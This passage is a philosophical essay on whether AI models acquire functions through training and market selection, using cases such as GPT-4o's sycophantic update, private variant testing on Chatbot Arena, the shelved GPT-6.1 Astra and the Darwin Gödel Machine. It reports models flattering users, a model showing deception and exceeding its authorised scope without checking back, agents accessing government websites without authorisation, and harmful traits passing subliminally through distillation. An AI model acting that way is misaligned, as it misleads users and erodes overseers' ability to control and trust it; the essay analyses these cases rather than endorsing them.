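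The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed. A preference passed on best when the add-on was of intermediate size, and not at all when they trained every weight. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. One student model, trained with its standard opening instruction, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction and 13% without it.

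In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the effect is weaker between different models but doesn't always vanish. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and its close relatives. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any of the comparison students, and the median gain among that 97% was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the share fell to 19% and the median gain to 0.8 points. They also got the effect when training every weight, so the add-on isn't strictly necessary.

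They then tried a richer form of distillation, in which the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to each possible next word. Preferences now passed between different models too, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. But nearly all of this evidence concerns favourite animals in small models, so complex traits may pass on less easily or change in the process. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) covers 30 traits and reports that transfer falls into clusters of related traits, and that how well any one trait passes on varies a lot.

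*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes the practical worry that a student model might acquire harmful tendencies from its teacher even if every training example is harmless. Removing objectionable text from the data wouldn't necessarily prevent this inheritance.

A trait doesn't get a proper function just by being copied. A fondness for owls could pass from teacher to student through ten generations of models without helping to explain why anybody made them, because the developers would have trained the same students if the first teacher had preferred cats.

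### Which thing has the ancestors?

Suppose a company sells an assistant whose second version becomes popular because its answers are brief. The company trains the third version from random weights, using the same training recipe as the second and a collection of the second version's answers. For the fourth version, it keeps the product's name but licenses an unrelated model from another firm.

Whether the third version has ancestors depends on what we are tracing. If we trace the weight file, the third version has none, and brevity can be at most a derived function until people start copying the new file because its answers are brief. If we trace the recipe, the third version descends from the second much as one heart descends from another. If we trace brevity, the third version got it directly from the second version's answers, whatever else changed.

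The fourth version has an ancestor only if we treat the branded product as the unit. Millikan's definition gives little support for this, since keeping a name doesn't make the new model resemble the old one. The product is a more natural unit for Parsons and Carlson's market formula, and perhaps for Preston. Even on their accounts, the new model would have to resemble the old one enough to count as the same type.

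The same choice affects how we count real models. Laufer and colleagues place Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B in separate families because each is available as its own base model. Chen and colleagues would place two such models in the same series.

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggests a different test for when two AI systems are the same. They must have the same technical function and meet the same trustworthiness criteria to a compatible degree, but they can differ physically. This test could help a hospital decide whether a retrained diagnostic system is still the one it approved. But it can't supply the unit for an etiological account, because we would need to know a system's function to identify its ancestors, and an etiological account uses those ancestors to determine the function.

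I think it is best to start with the trait, at least on Millikan's account, because her definition is about items with some copied character. For a trait such as brevity, we can ask what carried it from one model to the next, and whether it helps explain why the next model exists. Weights might carry it in one case and sample answers in another. The drawback is that a single model then belongs to many families at once. It may have its knowledge from a base model and its manner from a teacher, and each could have spread for a different reason. Showing that a model's brief answers have a proper function would not by itself tell us what the whole model is for.

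## Selection during training and selection among released models

A trait such as brevity could have two kinds of history. During training, an algorithm may have adjusted a model's weights because brief answers scored well. Later, the model's developer may have kept that model and dropped a wordier one because customers preferred it. People call both processes selection, but only the choice between models closely resembles the copying and competition in Millikan's account.

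### Adjusting one model and choosing between several

In pre-training, a language model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The *loss* is a number that measures how poor the prediction was. In *gradient descent*, the algorithm changes each weight slightly in whichever direction would have lowered the loss:

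θ(new) = θ(old) − *η* ∇*L*(θ(old)).

Here θ is the list of all the weights, *L* is the loss, ∇*L* measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and *η* sets the step size. The new weights overwrite the old ones, and the algorithm moves on to more text.

The training algorithm uses the gradient to calculate which small change would improve the model, then makes that change without building any of the alternatives, so no rival models compete during training. But when a company tests two finished variants and bases its next model on the better one, both variants exist and both have affected people.

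| | Training one model | Keeping and dropping models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation | Calculated changes to a single set of weights | Several actual models, which differ by design or by chance |
| Copying | Each set of weights replaces the one before | Later models inherit weights, data, methods or outputs from those kept |
| What is retained | Particular weights and the internal activity they produce | Whole models, with all their traits |
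| Who sets the criterion | The developer, who chooses the loss or reward, often with the help of paid raters | Developers, testers and customers, who may want different things |

The difference in the third row affects how easily we can tell what selection was *for*. Training can adjust one disposition and leave most others nearly unchanged. A company that keeps a whole model also keeps its tone, its errors and its tendency to use certain phrases, though perhaps only one of these traits explains why the company kept it.

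Selection among models can start before launch, as when a developer trains five variants and discards four. Some training also involves selection among real alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the alternatives are answers produced by a single model, and training favors those that score higher.

The two processes can also influence each other. If a company reuses a way of scoring answers because the last model trained with it sold well, customers have indirectly helped to select the scoring criterion for the next round of training.

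### Functions without copying

Millikan didn't discuss gradient descent, and her definition of a direct function fits it awkwardly. Successive sets of weights pass her test for copying, because different old weights would have led to different new ones. Earlier states of the model could also serve as the comparison cases that lack some feature. But her definition requires a comparison between actual things, while a gradient step depends on how the loss would change if the current weights were slightly different, not on how those earlier states performed.

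Millikan's notion of derived functions fits better. Like the mechanism by which sea otter pups learn what to eat, a training program has a general function that it performs in particular cases. People keep copying the program because it fits models to whatever data they give it. The weights it produces from a particular collection of text could then have the derived function of predicting that text, even without any competition among weights.

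Garson, who criticizes derived functions, would drop the requirement of copying. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) proposes that a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction *or* its differential retention within a population. Retention is differential when some items last longer than others because of what they do. Roloff reports that Garson thinks Millikan's theory can't account for the products of selection among neurons or for behaviour learned through reward.

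Neurons in the hippocampus illustrate the proposal. They have no offspring, but some persist longer than others because of their size, shape or connections. Garson holds that outlasting another neuron because of some characteristic activity is enough to give a neuron a new function. He says the same of an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one. The infant comes to use the piercing cry over the alternatives, so bringing the father becomes that cry's function.

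Garson argues mainly from parity. People accept the traditional theory because it explains why a trait is there and how it can malfunction, and because it agrees reasonably well with what biologists say. A theory that includes differential retention does the same, so he considers the restriction to copied things arbitrary.

Reinforcement learning looks much like Garson's example of the infant's cry. A chatbot produces various answers, some kinds earn higher scores, and the disposition to give them grows stronger. If Garson is right about the infant, it seems the chatbot's disposition could have a function too.

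Pre-training is a harder case because the model isn't trying out answers, so the competing items would have to be structures inside the network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes, for a different purpose, an experiment by Nanda and colleagues that seems to show such competition. They trained a small model on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. At first the model memorised the training examples, scoring 100% on them and poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had acquired a method that also worked on new sums. The memorised answers then disappeared from the network.

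So the general method outlasted the memorised answers, and arguably acquired a function by doing so. But both structures gave the right answers on the training examples, so something else, such as a penalty on large weights, must have favoured the general method. Cummins's problem about wings therefore arises here too. If we look only at the last round of competition, we may conclude that the method's function is to keep weights small rather than to add.

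### Hard rocks and soft rocks

The standard objection to Garson is that his theory implies that too many things have functions. On a beach with hard and soft rocks, the soft ones erode faster, and eventually only the hard ones remain, because of their hardness. But nobody thinks that hardness has the function of resisting erosion, or that a hard rock that wears away has malfunctioned. Kingsbury and others take such cases to show that functions require copying after all.

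Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, replies by defining a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Rocks scattered on a beach aren't a population, because a soft rock's erosion makes no difference to how long a hard one lasts. Neurons do form a population if they compete for connections, because one neuron's success can displace another.

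This handles the usual version of the example, but it has trouble with a version in which the waves grind the rocks together, so that each hard rock wears down the soft ones around it. The rocks then affect one another's chances of lasting, and some last longer because they are hard. Yet it still seems wrong to say that hardness has a function. Garson could deny that this is the right kind of influence, but he would then need to say what the right kind is.

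Structures inside a neural network probably meet his condition. When one structure already predicts a certain kind of word well, little loss remains on those examples, so the algorithm is less likely to build or strengthen another structure that does the same job. The structures' prospects therefore depend on each other. It is less clear that they are individuals, because a single weight can contribute to many abilities and researchers may be unable to say exactly where one structure stops and another starts.

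Gradient descent can also fit a straight line to a scatter of points by adjusting two numbers, the line's slope and its height. Each number affects how the algorithm changes the other, but neither is retained at the expense of a competitor. Garson's theory therefore needn't give them functions, although Millikan could say that the line has the derived function of fitting the points. A large network differs from the line in this respect only if its training retains some structures at the expense of others. The clock-arithmetic experiment suggests that this sometimes happens, but not that every part of a trained network has such a history.

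### What fine-tuning might select for

Several philosophers have argued that training gives a model's internal states functions. They mostly want to know whether those states represent anything, because on many theories a state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether anything inside a language model is about the world, independently of how people interpret it. Their two conditions are that an internal state carries information about something in the world and that a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. They think text can supply the information, since people who wrote about uranium, for example, were connected to uranium, if only through other people. Most human beliefs about uranium also depend on indirect connections of this kind.

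They base the history of selection mainly on *preference fine-tuning*, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their simplified example, judges rank answers only by how truthful they are, and the algorithm then raises the probability of the more accurate answers. Internal states that help the model produce such answers persist because they carry information about the world. The model's immediate task is still to predict the next token, but success now depends on facts outside the text.

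They acknowledge that training involves something like learning more clearly than it involves the relevant kind of selection. They answer that models undergo selection at least as much as other artifacts do, given how many design choices go into making them. This answer seems inadequate here, because a developer's choice between designs could give the whole model a function without giving one to any particular state inside it. Garson's theory or Millikan's derived functions would better explain how those states get functions.

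Goldstein and Levinstein argue more directly that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss, because configurations that reduce error are more likely to persist. They concede a "crucial disanalogy" with evolution, in that mutations are random whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss. They argue that this doesn't matter, because both are optimisation processes that create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

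They are probably right that randomness doesn't matter. Toolmakers vary their screwdrivers on purpose, and Millikan still assigns direct functions to the successful ones. But the reason they give is weak. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley ends up where its potential energy is lowest, but being low isn't its function. An etiological account requires the effect to explain why the thing is there, and a process that reliably ends up in one place isn't enough for that. The lack of competing copies is a bigger difference from evolution than the lack of randomness.

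Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine an untrained model that, by an extraordinary coincidence, gets the same weights as a trained one. They say its internal states would have no functions, as Millikan says of a person's accidental double. Even brief training afterwards would begin to give them some. Two models could therefore have identical weights but different functions, so nobody could determine a model's functions from its weights alone.

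By examining a model, researchers can find the role that something inside it plays now. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Li and colleagues then trained a separate program to work out the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and the program was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When they altered that activity as if a square had changed, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

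This shows that the activity has the *system* function of keeping track of the board. It has a proper function only if training also built or kept it because it improved predictions. That is likely here, because training rewarded only better predictions. The same inference is much less certain for a chatbot with many overlapping abilities. On an etiological account, though, a component that is hard to understand can still have a function, just as hearts had the function of pumping blood before anyone knew it.

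### Raters and the world

Judges can reward only what seems true to them. If most of them share a mistake, a state that tracks what educated people believe will do better than one that tracks the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave this problem out of their simplified example by having the judges rank answers by truth. In practice, fine-tuning may select for accuracy, for agreement with the judges, or for something that usually correlates with both.

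Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, grants that training involves genuine selection but asks what it selects for. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so its survival depends on the same world that its detector represents. A language model, however, succeeds by producing suitable text. The raters are in touch with the world, but only their verdicts on the text enter the training. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from theirs.

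He imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a language model from Earth. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal vacuum. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on the settlers' writing.

This is a good objection to the claim that the model's states are about the world in the way a frog's are, but a much weaker objection to the claim that they have functions. Cojocariu accepts that there is selection. Model states that last because they lead to text that raters like could have the function of producing such text. Other artifacts, such as screwdrivers, have functions even though people set their standard of success and the artifacts don't benefit from meeting it.

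The Mars example also doesn't show that the model lacks a world-involving function. If we moved the frog to a pond with no flies and plenty of drifting pellets, it would keep snapping at the pellets, and its detector would still have the function of catching flies. In Millikan's terms, the frog and the model are both outside their Normal conditions. Cojocariu can answer that the frog's detector at least responds to what is in front of it, while the model responds to text. But a state's function depends on its history rather than on how it is connected to the world now.

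Some newer systems also learn from more than verdicts on text. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention models for robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, bodily states and sequences of movements. They say training keeps at least some of these models' internal states because those states help the system choose actions that work. They also suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", since the pressures that shaped them differ so much from those that shaped human concepts. The functions of these states could be alien too. For example, a state's function might be to track a feature of text that helps prediction but that no human language has a word for.

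### Words that already have functions

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks philosophers should pay less attention to the inside of the model and more to the history of the words it uses, which is much longer than the model's own. He finds it odd that fine-tuning, a fairly marginal procedure, could determine whether a model means anything, when models already produced impressive text without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and meaning are separate, since many simple organisms have meaningful internal states. Their reply seems right, but Grindrod's positive proposal doesn't depend on his objection about fine-tuning.

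He applies Millikan's view that words survive because they are useful to speakers and hearers, a view she extends to grammatical forms. The function of declarative sentences, for example, is to give hearers true beliefs, and the function of imperatives is to get hearers to comply. A particular use gets its function from its line of descent, so it can have that function without any accompanying intention or other mental state. If a language model's words belong to the same line of descent as human speakers' words, they can have the same functions.

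Grindrod argues that something uses a word only if the word's function helps explain why it produces that word. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand therefore hasn't used the words. He also excludes a simple program that picks each word based only on the previous one. He thinks a large language model meets the condition because it has become sensitive to the reasons people had for using a word in one place and not another, though he admits that the explanation works differently in people.

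Unlike the ant, the simple program is not a clear case. It takes its words from human text and would have produced different words if people had written different ones. That is enough to meet Millikan's test for copying. A photocopied warning is still a warning, even though the photocopier is sensitive only to light and dark. So it may take less for a word to have a function than Grindrod suggests. A large model differs from the simple program in that it tends to produce words where they can perform their functions.

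A model's output can therefore have functions that come from the history of its language, from its training and from its lineage. Suppose a company's chatbot tends to add "See a doctor about that" when people mention a symptom. The sentence is an imperative, so on Millikan's account its function is to get the reader to see a doctor.

The disposition to produce this line has a different history. During fine-tuning, raters preferred answers that included it because it looked responsible, even when the symptom was trivial, so the algorithm strengthened the disposition. On Garson's theory, the disposition's function is to produce answers that raters approve of.

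Then the company tested two variants, one of which added the line more often. That variant drew fewer complaints, so the company kept it and trained the next model on its answers. The new model's habit is a copy of one that spread because it kept complaints down. If we extend Millikan's definition to this case, keeping complaints down is a direct function of the habit.

These functions belong to a sentence, a disposition and an inherited habit, and each can succeed or fail separately. If a man with a paper cut reads the sentence and ignores it, the imperative has failed, but the habit has caused no complaint. If a woman with a headache follows it, learns that she is well and complains to the company about the bill, the imperative has succeeded but the habit has failed. In both cases, the disposition has produced the kind of answer that the raters liked.

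## What markets, user ratings and tests select models for

The imagined company kept the variant that drew fewer complaints, and the extra advice about doctors was the reason only because the example was set up that way. A real variant may also be faster, more polite or better at arithmetic than its rivals. To know what the company's choice selected for, we would need to know which of these differences reduced complaints.

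### Selection of a trait and selection for it

*From Toys to Games* describes a child's toy that Sober uses to illustrate the problem. The toy has four platforms, with wide holes in the top one and narrower holes in each one below. It contains balls of different sizes and colours, and when somebody shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. Suppose that all the smallest balls are green. The toy then selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since painting a ball another colour wouldn't change whether it got through.

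So there was selection *of* green balls and selection *for* smallness. The blog post *Does teleology hang on in Venice* quotes Sober's slogan from *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that "'selection of' does not imply 'selection for'". "Selection of" describes only the result, that a certain kind of object became more common.

Organisms often have linked traits, for instance because one gene affects two of them. Linked traits can spread together even if only one helps the organism survive. The same can happen in AI models, since a single change in training can affect several kinds of answer. A trait can also become more common without any selection for it, so the drift towards shorter documentation on Hugging Face doesn't show that anybody preferred models with short documentation.

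### An example with four variants

Suppose a developer publishes four variants of a model that differ only in whether their answers are accurate and whether they flatter the user. Two years later, somebody counts each variant's descendants, meaning the later models that developers trained from its weights or on its answers.

| | Flattering | Plain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 6 | 2 |
| Inaccurate | 5 | 1 |

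The flattering variants have an average of 5.5 descendants and the plain ones 1.5, so flattery raises the average by 4. The accurate variants have an average of 4 and the inaccurate ones 3, so accuracy raises it by only 1. If the differences aren't due to chance and nothing else differs between the variants, there was selection for both traits, but much more for flattery.

The inaccurate flatterer has more than twice as many descendants as the accurate plain variant. Somebody who looked only at the most successful variant, which is accurate and has six descendants, could easily miss this and might think that accuracy explains its success.

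Now suppose the developer had never made the two mixed variants. That leaves an accurate flatterer with six descendants and an inaccurate plain model with one. If *a* is the contribution of accuracy and *f* the contribution of flattery, these numbers tell us only that

*a* + *f* = 5.

Flattery could account for 4 of the 5, as before, but accuracy could also account for all 5. Accuracy might also have added 7 while flattery subtracted 2. Counting more descendants of the same two variants wouldn't separate the two effects, because every accurate model in the comparison also flatters.

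The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that claims about what selection is for have roughly this problem, and that better evidence can't fix it. In a reply, Sober points out that on this view, even biologists who run careful experiments to find out which trait is being selected for are wasting their time. He treats that as a reason to reject one of Fodor's premises. I think Sober is right, at least about the example. There is something to find out, because users either did or didn't respond to the flattery, whether or not we can tell from the counts.

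A developer can also build the missing variants, which biologists can seldom do. For example, it can train a model that is accurate but plain and see how much people like it. That shows what users respond to now, which is good but not conclusive evidence of what they responded to two years ago.

### User ratings: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o is probably the best-documented case of user ratings affecting a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals already used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.

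Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response and launched it. None of the tests it used to make that decision measured sycophancy.

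OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

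User approval affected the model both in training and in the A/B test. Only the A/B test compared finished models, so it is closer to the four-variant example, though it lacked the mixed variants. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so a user who preferred the new version might have been responding to any of these changes.

OpenAI had looked at each change separately, and each had seemed beneficial. It initially thought the changes may have combined to cause the sycophancy. The four-variant example leaves out this possibility, because flattery adds 4 in that example whether or not the model is accurate. If traits interact, a developer can know the effect of each change by itself and still be wrong about their combined effect.

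Pleasing users led to a little further copying, but the evidence shows this for only one launch. OpenAI put copies of the new weights on its servers partly because the model had pleased people in the A/B test. It withdrew them within days, and nothing it has published shows that a later model inherited the flattery.

The failure may have had a longer influence than the success. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If it has since used those tests to choose which model variants to keep, it has selected against flattery.

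### Leaderboards: private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores. Leaving ties aside, it gives each model a skill level *β* such that the chance of model *i* beating model *j* is

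*P*(*i* beats *j*) = e^(*β*ᵢ) / (e^(*β*ᵢ) + e^(*β*ⱼ)).

This lets the site compare two models that have never met, through the opponents they have in common.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the rankings. They found that the site let a few companies test variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025, just before Meta released its Llama 4 models. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

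Picking the best of several scores biases the result upwards, because each score is partly luck. If *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ are the scores of *n* equally good variants, the expected value of the highest is greater than the expected value of any one of them:

*E*[max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)] > *E*[*s*ₖ].

Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising. But if a company published the higher score and retired the other entry, it would be selecting one copy over the other without selection for any trait, since the copies were identical.

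They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in the company's own tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of this gap probably reflects a real difference, although here too the margins of error overlap slightly.

Selection for Arena scores can also favour models that are good at the sort of prompt people type there, even if they aren't much better in general. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena's rankings, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for its performance on other tasks.

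The study shows that Meta could choose among 27 variants, but the researchers couldn't see the private scores, so it doesn't show how Meta chose. A model on the leaderboard also wasn't necessarily the one its developer offered to customers. If a company wins votes with one variant and sells another, the votes haven't selected the one it sells, although they may have helped its sales.

Votes and prompts could still influence later models as training data. Developers who run their own models for the Arena can collect every prompt that visitors send to those models, and Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. The fine-tuning experiment shows that such data would be useful. If a developer trained its next model on votes for its last one, the training could copy the traits that won those votes. For any particular model, though, the study provides evidence of at most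 one decision, about which variant to publish.

### Demand: the return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some people had become attached to the model, which had a reputation for trying to please.

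Subscribers said they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026). Bringing GPT-4o back was a single decision about an existing model, but OpenAI says the feedback also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality, give more help with creative work, and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is.

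This is the strongest evidence in any of the commercial cases that a model's effect on users influenced its successors. Like brevity in the earlier example, warmth could have passed from GPT-4o to its successors even without shared weights. By Millikan's test, this would count as copying if a curt GPT-4o, loved by users for its curtness, would have led to curter successors. OpenAI's account makes this plausible, but OpenAI doesn't say how closely the new models' manner follows GPT-4o's.

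The protest also doesn't show exactly what the selection was for. People who had built their working habits around GPT-4o had a reason to want it back even if they found its manner irritating. A company can ask its customers for their reasons, which has no equivalent in natural selection, but people can be wrong about why they like something.

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from general use in ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though business customers could still use it inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. One reason OpenAI gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure is low partly because people had to pay for access and pick the model over newer ones, so it reflects convenience as well as preference. OpenAI's other reason was that the improvements to the newer models were now in place.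 If so, GPT-4o was retired partly because its successors had taken on what people liked about it, and an account that traced only its weight file would miss the possible success of its warmth.

### Release tests: GPT-6.1 Astra

A model can also fail before any customer sees it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the company saw what it considered high levels of deception, and that the model would go beyond what it was asked to do without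 checking back.

OpenAI had already measured this kind of overstepping in the model's predecessor. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its intended scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time when run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI presents the test as one way it checks whether models understand what users want, but doesn't say that a worse result would have blocked the release, so we can't conclude that GPT-6 Astra is available because it passed.

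GPT-6.1 Astra may illustrate how selection for one trait can also favor another trait linked to it. Customers want a model that doesn't give up easily. But a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle may also be more likely to get around one that somebody put there on purpose. If both tendencies come from the same training, rewarding persistence will also produce overstepping. Models that overstep would then be selected for their persistence, not for their overstepping. This explanation is a conjecture, and nothing OpenAI has said publicly about the model confirms it.

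A release test could then select against the unwanted half of the package. The test doesn't cause any copying by itself, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was one decision about one model. Such decisions would matter more if OpenAI repeatedly dropped models that overstep and built new ones from those that don't. Staying within bounds would then help explain why the later models exist, and GPT-6.1 Astra would be one of the comparison cases that Millikan's definition requires.

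It is also unclear how much the test results explain the decision. Beaumont reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The companies were under pressure to show that they could control such systems, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI may have shelved the model because it overstepped in the tests, because releasing it would have looked reckless, or both.

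### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In all these cases, somebody at a company decided what happened to each variant. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a system in which software makes these choices. The system works on *coding agents*, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. Each agent's own code covers its tools and how it works through a problem, and the agent can edit that code like any other code.

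The system goes through the following cycle:

1. It keeps an archive of the agents it has found so far.
2. It picks some of them as parents, favouring those with higher scores on a benchmark, which is a standard set of programming tasks.
3. Each parent makes a changed version of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agents, adds those worth keeping to the archive and discards the rest.

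Because the archive keeps many agents, not only the current best, an agent with a mediocre score can still have descendants many steps later.

Here, solving benchmark tasks clearly leads to further copying, repeatedly and in competition with actual rivals. An agent with a higher score is more likely to become a parent, and its offspring start out with its code. If we extend Millikan's definition to these agents, this case fits it best, and a change to the code that spread because it helped agents solve such tasks would have solving them as a direct proper function.

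However, a change can spread without improving performance. Suppose an agent rewrites its search tool and, in the same edit, renames a few variables. The better tool raises the agent's score, and its offspring inherit both changes. There was selection of the new names but not selection for them, because they didn't contribute to the higher score. Researchers can check this fairly easily by undoing one change and testing the resulting mixed variant.

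People still choose the benchmark for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its agents can't rewrite the fixed procedure for keeping agents and picking parents. The system evolves the code around a language model, not the model's weights. It is therefore a good example of selection without a human choosing each variant, but not of selection without human standards or of a model lineage in the usual sense.

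Later systems have changed the standard of selection as well as the agents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure that applies to a whole *clade*, which in biology means an ancestor and all its descendants. This favours agents whose descendants do well, not just agents that do well themselves, so an agent could be copied because it is easy to improve. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a problem, which is more like an animal learning than a population evolving.

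*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. That would make it harder to say what the system selects for, because the way it produces variants could change from one generation to the next.

### Few competitors, fast turnover and foresight

The Darwin Gödel Machine can compare many agents on the same tasks. Companies choose among far fewer finished models, often just a new version and the one it would replace. This is like the example without the mixed variants, except that the two models usually differ in many more than two traits. Luck also matters more when there are few competitors. A model may survive because its only rival had a technical fault during launch week, or because a competitor raised its prices.

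Records can partly make up for this. OpenAI has said why it released the April 2025 update and why it withdrew it, whereas biologists have no comparable statement about the finches of the Galápagos. But a stated reason explains what the decision-makers were responding to, which may be a test result or a complaint rather than the trait that produced it.

When a company replaces its models quickly, it is harder for one model's effects to influence its successors. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A company on that schedule has to do much of the work on its next model before it knows how customers will respond to the last one.

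The top of Chatbot Arena has sometimes changed even faster. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead the next day. Google can't have learned much in a day that it used to train the new leader. Singh and colleagues think companies were more likely testing several variants at once. In such cases, selection works mainly among existing variants, and what the winner did affects later models only if somebody learns from it.

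Quick succession also has the opposite effect, because it allows more generations in a given period. If each model inherits something from the one before, a company that releases several models a year can build up a history of selection that would take a screwdriver maker decades. This depends on feedback on earlier models arriving in time to influence later ones. ChatGPT's ratings arrive within days, but a school may need years to find out whether a tutoring model has helped its pupils.

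Developers choose models partly for what they expect them to do. GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping never harmed a customer, because OpenAI acted on what it saw in testing and on what might have happened after a release. Natural selection, by contrast, can't remove a variant for harm it hasn't yet done. A developer may also keep a model because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong. The expected effect then never occurs, as with the racing car's tail, so on Millikan's definition it could be a derived function but not a direct one.

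Developers can also use foresight to separate traits that arrived together. OpenAI tried to keep GPT-4o's warmth while training against its flattery, and it gave users a separate control for warmth. This approach deliberately produces mixed variants, which have one trait without the other. If the company later keeps the settings that people choose most, there will be much better evidence about which trait the selection is for.

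### Correct answers, pleased users and revenue

Suppose that a company has plenty of variants to compare and finds that the one it kept answers questions correctly, pleases users and earns revenue. We don't have to decide which of these effects the selection was for, because, unlike size and colour, one brings about another. The model earns revenue by pleasing users, and it pleases them, at least some of the time, by answering correctly.

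A version of this problem arises in debates about animal minds. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies and therefore food. Did selection favour its detector for responding to small dark things, to flies or to food? Artiga (2011) says in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* that the most common way to settle such questions is to apply Sober's distinction, and that the philosophers Goode and Griffiths seriously challenged this use of it. The distinction separates a cause from something that merely accompanies it, but it doesn't choose between two links in the same causal chain, or between a broad and a narrow description of one process, and several such descriptions can be true together.

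Suppose that each of the four variants gets one descendant for every million dollars it earns, and that the accurate flatterer earns $6 million and the inaccurate plain model $1 million. The variants are then copied for earning revenue, with flattery worth $4 million and accuracy $1 million. Credit for the copying can be divided between flattery and accuracy, since a variant can have either without the other. Revenue doesn't take a share of that credit, because it is what both traits brought in.

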